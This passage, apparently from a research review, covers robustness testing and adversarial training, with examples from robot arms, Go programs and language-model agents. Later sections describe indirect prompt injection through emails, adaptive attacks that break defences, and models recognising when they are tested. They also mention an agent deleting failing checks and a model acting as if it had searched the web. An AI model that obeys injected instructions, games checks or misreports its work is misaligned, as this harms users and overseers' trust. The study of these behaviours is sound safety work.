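| Change | Successful episodes | Critical episodes | Preventable by freezing the arm |
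|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box moving at a constant speed | 44 | 68 | 27 |

All five changes were new to the arm, but some were more dangerous than others. Episodes that reached the target were not always safe. With the heavy box, the successful and critical episodes add up to 112, but only 100 episodes were run, so in at least 12 of them the box both fell and reached the target. Freezing the arm would not have prevented most of the moving box's falls, probably because the box could slide off the table by itself. A policy that caught the box might have prevented some of them, so "preventable" here means preventable by freezing the arm.

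Haider and colleagues compared three detectors. One measured the distance to the nearest state in the training data, one predicted the next several states, and one learned the task's dynamics. They first scored the detectors in the usual way, by how well they could tell steps in the changed environments from steps in the original one. All three averaged about 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

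The detectors did much worse when the experimenters measured whether the alarm came in time. To prevent a fall, they had to freeze the arm 10 to 20 steps beforehand, on average, depending on the change. The detectors gave a timely alarm in 52 to 65 percent of critical episodes, averaged over the five changes, and raised false alarms in 81 to 85 percent of the other episodes. The first figure slightly understates the detectors' performance, because it appears to count the moving box's 41 unpreventable falls as misses.

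The heavy box looks like any other box until the arm tries to lift it. The dynamics detector did best here, giving a timely warning in 13 of the 30 critical episodes, but it also raised an alarm in about 39 of the 70 episodes without a fall. For boxes near the edge of the table, the distance detector gave a timely warning in 11 of 12 critical episodes but raised an alarm in about 76 of the 88 others.

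Most of these false alarms correctly flagged an unfamiliar situation, but the situation wasn't dangerous. Haider and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific". An arm that froze at every alarm would abandon most of the harmless episodes and still drop many boxes. An attacker who wanted only to halt it could do so with something odd but harmless. If the arm called a person instead, that person would have little time to react and might learn to ignore the alarms.

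Whether an unnecessary stop counts as a failure depends on what we measure. An arm that freezes has failed if we measure the return for moving boxes, but has done well if we count falls. Haider and colleagues therefore keep the two measures separate. They give the example of a self-driving car, which may slow down in an unknown situation but must never crash.

### Reasons to test there anyway

These problems make failures outside the training distribution harder to interpret, but the tests are still necessary. The robot arm succeeded in 99 percent of episodes with the original box and 14 percent with a larger one. Testing with only the original box would not have revealed this, and box sizes can change in a working warehouse. Haider and colleagues therefore consider testing before release insufficient and want checks to continue while the system is in use.

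Such tests can also show designers what the training levels lack. Nobody could tell from the original CoinRun levels that the agent was ignoring the coin. Moving the coin showed the designers which levels to add, and adding a small number helped a lot. But testers can try only the changes they think of. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their five disturbances stopped being truly unknown once they had written them down.

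Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to environments the generator can produce. A saboteur in the warehouse can pour oil on the floor or move the sign that marks the packing station. If the robot then drives to the east wall because the station was always there in training, the saboteur has succeeded, whether the fault lies in the robot or its training.

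## Does adversarial training remove failures or move them?

Suppose the warehouse robot's designers discover the pocket of five obstacles that traps it. They put the pocket into one in ten training layouts, and the robot learns to back out. This is adversarial training, in which an agent trains on environments that someone has picked or altered to make it fail. It changes the training distribution, since the pocket used to appear in only one layout in 100,000. A second test on the pocket therefore shows only that the robot has learned to handle a case it trained on.

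The robot may also fail in a different pocket, made of seven obstacles, which the generator produces once in 10 million layouts. If no other traps remain, retraining has cut the probability of failure on a random layout to about a hundredth of what it was. But a saboteur who can build any layout will still stop the robot every time, by building the seven-obstacle pocket instead.

A tester has to search again with the retrained robot as the victim to find the second pocket, because the old attacks all lead to the first. The humanoid runner in You Shall Not Pass similarly learned to beat one adversary and then lost to newly trained ones. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that adversarial training often fails against attacks that differ from those used in training. Peng and colleagues report that an existing retraining defence works in a contest between one victim and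 one adversary, provided the defender knows the adversary in advance.

### Three defences for a Go program

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained new adversaries against versions of KataGo and a similar program that might resist the cyclic attack, in which KataGo lets an opponent capture a large loop of its stones. They considered Go a favourable case for the defender because the programs play far better than people, the adversary can only make legal moves, and a person can easily teach a novice to stop the attack.

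The first defence, which KataGo's developers adopted in December 2022, was to start 0.08 percent of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The developers later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more such positions. After this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained a later version of that adversary further against the KataGo network of December 2023, and it won 65 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The developers added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but another adversary won 75 percent of games against the network of May 2024 with the same amount of search.

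For the second defence, the experimenters spent nine rounds alternately training a victim and an adversary, starting from the undefended KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once its win rate stopped rising, they froze the victim and trained the adversary against it. With 256 visits per move, each victim soon won over 95 percent of games against the adversary it was training on, and could also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the final adversary won 59 percent of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits per move.

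The third defence changed the architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule breaks down for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary had never played this program and is weak enough that amateurs beat it, yet it won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits.

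The table shows how well the new adversaries did. Its last column compares the computing power used to train each adversary, including the earlier networks it started from, with that used to train its victim.

| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of victim's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
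| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's last figure is so high because the transformer was trained only briefly. The extra training the cyclic adversary needed to beat it still took less computing power than training the transformer.

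The defences made attacks harder. The original adversary won 97 percent of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, a rate none of the new adversaries matched against the defended KataGo networks. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits and stopped improving. But the nine rounds also made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo won 66 percent of games against the nine-round victim.

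### The same weakness in new shapes

The cyclic attacks in the table differ mainly in the size and position of the loop and in the shape of the adversary's small group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can stop any of them by capturing the inner group before the adversary captures the loop. A defended network can learn to handle one version and still lose to another.

The number of cyclic attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the new adversaries began as copies of older cyclic ones. Two adversaries are more informative because they started from an early version, saved before it had learned the cyclic strategy. One of them, trained against the nine-round victim, still found a cyclic attack with about 5 percent of the victim's computing power. Nine rounds of defence had therefore left the weakness easy to find, at least when the victim searched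 little.

The other found the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. The exchange brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

Whether the new cyclic attacks lie outside the defended network's training distribution depends on how finely we describe them. Training included many games with a large loop under attack, so the new attacks are outside the distribution only if we also consider the exact shape of the group within the loop, and perhaps not even then. A Go player would ignore that shape, because the same defence works for all of them, but the network's results suggest that what it has learned depends more on the shape.

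### Training against an adversary that pushes

Adversarial training can also begin before anyone has found a particular failure. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots together with an adversary that pushes them and earns whatever reward they lose. In the walking task, for example, the adversary applies forces to both feet. The experimenters alternated between training the robot against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against a frozen robot. They kept training the adversary because the robot could otherwise learn to cope with only one pattern of pushes.

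The purpose is to prepare the robot for differences between the simulator and the real world. Nobody can list all these differences, but many act like extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, acts like a force opposing the foot's motion. A robot that copes with every push up to some strength might therefore cope with a new floor.

The limit on how hard the adversary can push plays a similar role to α in conditional value at risk. A stronger adversary makes the robot train on a worse fraction of possible outcomes. If the adversary is too strong, the robot can't do the task at all.

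Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five robot tasks, using an adversary that only applied forces to the robot. These policies did better than ordinarily trained ones after the experimenters changed the robot's mass or the friction, which suggests that robustness to one kind of change carried over to others. However, in four of the tasks they also had a higher average return when nothing had changed, so part of their advantage may come from being better at the task.

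Adversaries that push too hard are still a problem for this method. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, recorded the states that a simulated walker visited during such training. In many of them it was close to the ground and barely moving, and there was little to learn from a robot that had already fallen. They changed the adversary's reward to

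r_adv = −(r + R(s)),

where r is the walker's reward and R(s) is a penalty that grows as the walker becomes less stable. The adversary now loses reward if it keeps the walker in such states. In a comparison with five random seeds, weakening the attacks whenever the walker was unstable led to higher and more consistent returns than strengthening them or ignoring stability.

### Training on levels with high regret

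Another way to prevent hopeless training environments is to reward the adversary for the agent's regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang et al., 2023) describes three versions of this approach, which researchers call unsupervised environment design.

- In PAIRED, a "teacher" network designs each level, and two agents attempt it. The teacher's reward is the second agent's return minus the first agent's. A sealed maze earns it nothing, because both agents fail.
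- Prioritized level replay has no network that designs levels. It draws them from an ordinary generator, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the ones with the highest regret for further training.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes random edits to the levels it has kept, and retains the results if their regret is high.

In theory, if PAIRED's training reaches an equilibrium, the first agent has the lowest possible worst-case regret. But PAIRED's teacher is hard to train. In a maze task, it has to set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward. In a car-racing task, the first agent fell behind the second early on, so the teacher could earn rewards with very simple tracks that only the second agent could drive. After 5 million training steps, the first agent still couldn't drive round a simple circular track. Mediratta and colleagues made PAIRED competitive again with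 several changes, such as having the first agent imitate the second.

Level replay can present only levels that the generator has already produced, so it makes rare levels more common without adding new ones. ACCEL's edits and PAIRED's teacher can create levels outside the generator's support. Samvelyan describes MAESTRO, which picks level-opponent pairs that produce high regret. Samvelyan tests the resulting agents on race tracks and arenas designed by people.

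Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret-based training to prevent goal misgeneralisation, such as when a mouse learns to run to the corner of a maze instead of the cheese. Ordinary training can leave this habit in place when the mazes that expose it are rare, but an adversary that seeks high regret would present those mazes.

They prove that ideal training of this kind solves the problem. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy has zero regret in every maze. Suppose training brings the mouse's worst-case regret down to 0.02. Its average regret in deployment is then also at most 0.02, however often each maze comes up. A mouse that always runs to the corner can't meet this condition, because its regret is far higher when the cheese is elsewhere. The guarantee covers only mazes that the adversary could have chosen, and it requires a correct reward in each of them.

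Their experiments used three tasks in small grid worlds. The share of training levels that exposed the wrong goal was either zero or between 0.001 and 10 percent. After training, the experimenters tested each agent on 256 levels, nearly all of which exposed the wrong goal.

When the wrong goal was the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with a share of 1 percent, about a tenth of what ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000. At a share of zero, level replay had nothing to amplify, and ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

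The results depended on how accurate the regret estimates were. In the task with keys and chests, where estimates from past runs work poorly, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to rely on them.

These tests used sampled levels rather than a new search for the worst one, so they may have missed some failures. One check kept the walls of a maze fixed and varied the cheese across 122 positions. Agents trained with the stronger methods succeeded for more positions than those trained with the weaker ones. An agent can therefore learn the right goal for much of the maze and still fail in other parts of it.

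### Robustness to a different kind of change

An agent trained against calculated changes to its observations may still be vulnerable to simpler ones. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested this with three groups of Atari agents. One group had ordinary training, and the other two were trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL, methods that protect against small changes to any pixel. SA-DDQN penalises the network if a change within the permitted distance would make it prefer a different action. RADIAL calculates how far such changes could shift the network's estimates of each action's value, and penalises harmful overlaps between the resulting ranges.

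Korkmaz then altered the frames without using any information about the agents, for example by raising the brightness, rotating the picture a few degrees or shifting it a pixel or two. The game never produces such frames, so they were new to all three groups. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel caused an almost total collapse in the adversarially trained agents' performance but hardly affected the ordinary agents. Korkmaz reports similar results for various degrees of contrast, rotation and compression artefacts.

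The results at fixed settings are more mixed. Most alterations destroyed the performance of all three groups, so there is little to compare. Blur was an exception. In the game BankHeist, the SA-DDQN agent lost 0.3 percent of its possible score under blur, and the ordinary agent lost 98 percent. The general claim that ordinary agents are more robust is therefore based on the tests with varying strengths, and it doesn't hold for every alteration.

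Korkmaz argues that calculated changes mostly add fine detail to the picture, so agents that train against them become robust to changes in fine detail but more vulnerable to broad changes, such as a shift in overall brightness. This explanation fits the results for brightness and blur, but it fits those for compression artefacts less well. The artefacts also affect fine detail, yet the adversarially trained agents reportedly coped worse with them.

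*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* tests whether RADIAL also protects against changes to the environment itself, using Overcooked, a game in which one agent controls two cooks who make and serve soup. The counters normally start empty, but the attacker may make up to three changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on a counter. A player could make these changes during an ordinary game, but the attack excludes any that often occurred in the agent's own games. Random changes also did more damage after the experimenters excluded the familiar ones, so unfamiliarity probably contributed to the failures.

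The paper also proposes a two-phase defence. The agent first learns to act in an altered kitchen much as it would in the normal one, because it has nothing to learn from if it earns no reward there. It then continues with reinforcement learning from a mixture of the normal start, five starts chosen by the attack and five random ones. The table compares this defence with three alternatives, one of which uses the same mixture of starts without the first phase. The figures are average scores over six kitchen layouts.

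| Training | Normal start | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ordinary training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Mixture of starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Two-phase defence | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL's protection carried over a little. It scored more than twice as high under attack as ordinary training did, but it lowered the normal score by a third. Training on altered kitchens helped far more but did not remove the weakness, since the attack still lowered the score much more than random changes did.

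### Losing one sensor

An experiment on missing sensors shows that failures can persist even when training includes every environment the adversary could choose. *ADMISSABLE* (Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues, 2026) trained three simulated robots to move forward with one sensor reading missing for the whole episode. The robots received 11, 17 and 105 readings, and a separate input identified the missing one.

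In the baseline, each reading was equally likely to be missing, so the robot with 105 readings trained without any given reading in about 1 percent of its episodes. It still performed catastrophically when the experimenters removed the reading it depended on most. That case was well within the training distribution and far more common than the traps in the warehouse.

The adversarial version removes reading i with a probability proportional to

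1/(aᵢ − l + ε),

where aᵢ is the robot's current average return without that reading, l is a lower limit on returns (zero in this experiment) and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the robot earns 100 without one particular reading and 2,000 without any of the other 104. The method then removes the critical reading in about 16 percent of episodes instead of 1 percent. The experimenters recalculated these probabilities every 5,000 steps as the robot improved.

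The adversarially trained robots had better worst-case returns in all three tasks, and the advantage was greatest for the robot with 105 readings. The baseline's collapse was therefore avoidable, since a better policy existed. The adversary had at most 105 options, so the experimenters could check every attack. When the worst case improved, they could be sure that the failure had not moved to another sensor.

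### Too little variety, poor generalisation or a limit of the method

Tseng and colleagues consider two main explanations for why their defences failed. One is that training contains too little variety. In self-play, KataGo always faces an opponent with its own strength and blind spots, and nine rounds of attacks add only nine more opponents, most of which play similarly. The other is that the defences generalise poorly. A network trained on many loops under attack should not need separate training for each shape of the group inside them.

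The sensor experiment suggests that variety isn't enough, since the baseline included every possible case and still failed. The maze experiments suggest the same, because level replay succeeded where ordinary training failed with the same share of revealing mazes. In both settings, the adversary helped by making the agent practise its worst cases more often. In Go, though, nobody can list all the cases, so the network has to generalise from the attacks it was trained on.

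The two explanations are hard to distinguish using the Go results, because better generalisation would reduce the variety of attacks needed in training. If variety is the main problem, training against many more attacks should make each new one much harder to find. Tseng and colleagues think this may work, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. The bottleneck is finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their nine rounds. If generalisation is the main problem, each new attack will take about as much computing power to find as the last. Results against the nine-round victim give evidence for both explanations. An adversary trained separately against it plateaued at a 4 percent win rate with 4,096 visits, but the adversary from the final round won 42 percent of games even with 65,536.

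The proof about minimax regret is evidence that adversarial training can produce a robust agent, and so is the sensor experiment, where the method worked and the experimenters could verify it. In practice, the method is limited by how well the adversary finds failures. In three of the nine rounds against KataGo, the new adversary did relatively badly, and a defender who stopped after one of them would have wrongly concluded that the victim was robust. The final adversary later beat those victims too, even when they searched deeply, so the earlier adversaries had probably just got stuck.

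On this evidence, adversarial training can remove failures when the defender can check nearly everything the adversary might do, but in Go it has mostly moved them to nearby positions and made them harder to find.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest changing the threat model by letting the victim keep learning while under attack. An attacker could then no longer practise indefinitely against a frozen policy. But developers who validate a policy before using it would have to validate it again after every update.

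## How does the distinction apply to language-model agents?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools that let it read a mailbox, edit files or run programs and receive the results as more text. The environment configuration is then everything in place before the agent starts, including the user's request and the contents of the files, web pages and emails it can open.

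The warehouse generator gives every layout a known probability, but a language model's training gives no such probabilities for the situations an agent meets. The model first learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing programs. Developers don't publish the text or the tasks in full, and even if they did, it would sometimes be unclear whether a situation was inside the training distribution. Suppose an agent that manages a mailbox opens a stranger's email asking it to forward the user's invoices. The text probably includes many such emails, but the model learned from them only to predict their wording. If no reinforcement-learning task included one, the model has seen this kind of email but has never been trained to act on one.

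### Substitutes for the training distribution

Testers therefore choose a reference distribution that they can sample from or calculate, such as the output of a test-task generator. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, then used a small sample of them to predict how a model would respond to the rest. The remaining requests are in-distribution relative to the generator, like new Procgen levels, but real users may write quite differently.

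Another option is to use the probability that a language model assigns to a text:

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. As with the warehouse layouts, any particular long document is extremely improbable, however ordinary it is. The probability also measures only how familiar the text is. The email about the invoices could be as probable, word for word, as an honest one.

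Testers can also replay real conversations, which replaces the training distribution with an estimate of the deployment distribution. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT traffic. They cut off each conversation after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

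When the rate of a misbehaviour in ordinary use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. On the categories where a comparison was possible, they were right 92 percent of the time, while prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before were right 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

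The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4, so any remaining error came from the simulated environment and not from a change in the conversations. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

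Agents make this problem harder because their tools act on files and services that change. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When another model was shown a real and a simulated ending and asked to pick the real one, it chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of earlier tool results.

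Replayed traffic also misses new uses of a model and very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Only the developer has access to the traffic, and a public substitute was less accurate. Replaying WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

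### Estimating failures too rare to observe

After choosing a reference distribution, testers can try to estimate failure probabilities too small to measure by random sampling. Replies vary because users send different requests and because the model usually samples its tokens at random, so even the same request can receive different replies. In the notation used for the robot, f(c) is the probability of a bad reply to request c.

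In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) removed the second source of chance by always taking the model's most probable token. They estimated how often a random input makes a small model produce one particular token, choosing tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They determined the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

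Importance-sampling methods search for inputs that make the model produce a given token, then correct the estimate of the token's probability for the bias that the search introduces. Another method records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling was more accurate than this method, and both outperformed random sampling.

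However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, left out this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. They propose a method that reaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages, much as nine successive chances of 1 in 10 give 1 in a billion. This method did best in most comparisons that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The recombination method did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

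These experiments used models with at most four layers and inputs made of independently drawn tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models and whole replies, but estimated f(c) for one request at a time. Given 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent when it always chose the most probable token, and at least one harmful reply to 74 percent when it answered each request 10,000 times with randomly sampled tokens.

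Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed by shifting the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then reweighting the results. This matched the estimates from random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the weights instead of the activations to make the model riskier. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and devotes more of the sampling to partly written replies that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

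### Forecasting the worst request

Jones and colleagues forecast f(c) for the riskiest of n requests using a much smaller test. If Q(n) is the value of f(c) that one request in n exceeds, their method assumes that for large n

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−b),

where the constants C and b come from a line fitted to the ten riskiest test requests. Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful reply and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a chance of about 0.2 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

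In tests with requests about dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

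The method assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, but its forecasts can be wrong even when this assumption holds. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) randomly split WildChat prompts marked as toxic into a small test set and a larger "deployment" set. They used the test set to forecast the highest probability, across the deployment set, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

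Their explanation is that deployment can contain a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. For example, the warehouse robot's pocket would appear in about ten of a million deliveries on new layouts, but probably not in a test of 1,000 random layouts. If the robot's performance on ordinary layouts gives no hint of the pocket, no method of extrapolation can predict the failure. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrain the agent so that its performance on ordinary inputs becomes a better guide to its worst failures. In a grid world with rare traps, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about as much as training for a higher return did.

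### Instructions hidden in documents

An attacker doesn't have to follow any of these distributions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read. For example, a user asks for a summary of new emails, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward private messages to the attacker. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that current models don't perfectly distinguish instructions they should follow from data they should only process.

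This attack resembles the hostile opponents in Go more than the falsified sensor readings, because the agent reads the email accurately and anyone is allowed to send one. Forwarding the messages is the agent's mistake, since it could have summarised the email and ignored the instruction. Whether the email is inside the training distribution can change from one version of a model to the next. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on such attacks, so its training may have covered tricks that were new to earlier versions.

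The attacker also has to work with an unknown distribution, since it doesn't know what the user will ask or what the mailbox contains. Shi and colleagues write its goal as finding the text x_adv that maximises

E[A(x_user, d_priv, x_adv)],

where A is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, x_user is the user's request and d_priv the private data. The average is over the real requests and data, which the attacker can't sample. It therefore practises on invented ones and hopes that the attack carries over.

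Testers often measure a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared such fixed attacks with attacks adapted to each defence. One defence they tested marks the trusted text with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these defences, fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1 percent of the time, while an adaptive automated search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. In an online competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

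Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, some against hidden instructions and others against jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's safety training. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, though the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Three of the 12 defences involved training the model on earlier attacks.

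The low rate is for attacks written before seeing the defence, and the high rate is for an attacker with plenty of time and computing power to search for its weaknesses. The high rate therefore does not mean that 95 percent of malicious emails would hijack an agent. How often agents are hijacked in use also depends on how many people make that effort. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not limit the attacker's resources, so their results don't show whether the defences forced attackers to use more resources, as the defences in Go did.

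Shi and colleagues likewise found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on their fixed test set. They report that training on attacks made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. But some models that were better at following instructions were also easier to attack, since they followed injected instructions better too. They tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products, so their attack success rates would not apply directly to those products.

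### Tests that a model can recognise

A test can also differ from deployment in ways its designers didn't intend. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias a test in either direction. A model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

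Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, and they searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for remarks about how its work would be overseen or graded.

| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
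| The reasoning states that this is a test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning discusses oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures. The first row also gives a minimum distance between traditional tests and deployment. The transcripts that the copy labels as tests make up at least 98.9 percent of the traditional-test distribution and 5.38 percent of the deployment distribution, so the two overlap very little.

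That doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests. The copy relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, and a mathematics problem is equally hard whether or not it looks like an exam. The second and third rows are more worrying, because such reasoning more often seemed to affect the model's decisions in alignment tests than in the replays.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using only a model's internal activations. The classifiers scored above 0.7 for all six models, where 0.5 is guessing. The activations therefore carry some information about the difference, though this does not show that the models use it. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment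 because the model so often said it was being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) counts a mention of a test even if it appears in only one of several attempts, because the model may have suspected a test in the others without saying so.

More recent tests appear to be harder to recognise as tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions being tested when given safety tests and when given deployment prompts. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak test, where Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. That remark would be just as accurate if a user attempted a jailbreak in deployment, and the developers think it may help Beam resist.

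The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checks the realism of its tests by comparing them with real sessions in which its own staff used the coding agent Claude Code. One measure is how well a model can tell the tests from the real sessions when asked. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) acknowledges that some suspicion of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform. If models were later given the same tasks in deployment, they would probably have the same suspicion there, so the test would still be a reasonable guide to their behavior.

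### When is a test case too adversarial?

A model can fail a realistic test without being misaligned, because a tester who tries hard enough can often find a prompt that makes a well-behaved model do something harmful. UK AISI's research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, asks how to tell when a test case has become too adversarial to count as evidence of misalignment. Simply jailbreaking a model does not show that it is innately misaligned. According to the agenda, UK AISI knows of no earlier work on this question.

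How the distinction applies depends partly on the claim being tested. Shi and colleagues distinguish safety from security using the example of a battery. Its safety depends on how often it fails in normal use, and its security depends on how easily someone can make it fail remotely. A test of a security claim is fair, however harsh, if a real attacker could do the same. A claim that an agent is misaligned is about what it does without pressure, so it matters how much pressure the test applies.

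Suppose a tester wants to know whether a coding agent deletes failing checks to make its work look finished. The agent never does so on the tester's first prompt. The tester then has a language model write 500 variations and finds one on which the agent deletes the checks 80 percent of the time. The agent may just be following instructions if that variation says that only a clean report matters, but following instructions doesn't excuse the deletions if the variation is an ordinary request in different words.

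How the tester found the prompt also matters. If the 500 variations were independent draws from one generator, the average failure rate across them is at least 0.8/500, or 0.16 percent, because the other 499 rates can't be negative. That would be a serious fault in an agent with millions of users. If the tester instead refined one prompt step by step to cause the failure, this minimum doesn't apply, and the final prompt may be one that no user would write. Picking the worst of many random mazes differs from optimising a maze's structure in the same way.

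Angell and colleagues provide a real example of how much wording matters. They had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful reply. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the chance was 19 percent. Even if the other 24 never produced a harmful reply, the average chance across the 25 would still be 0.76 percent, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original request. A tester who tried only the original wording would have judged the model far too safe.

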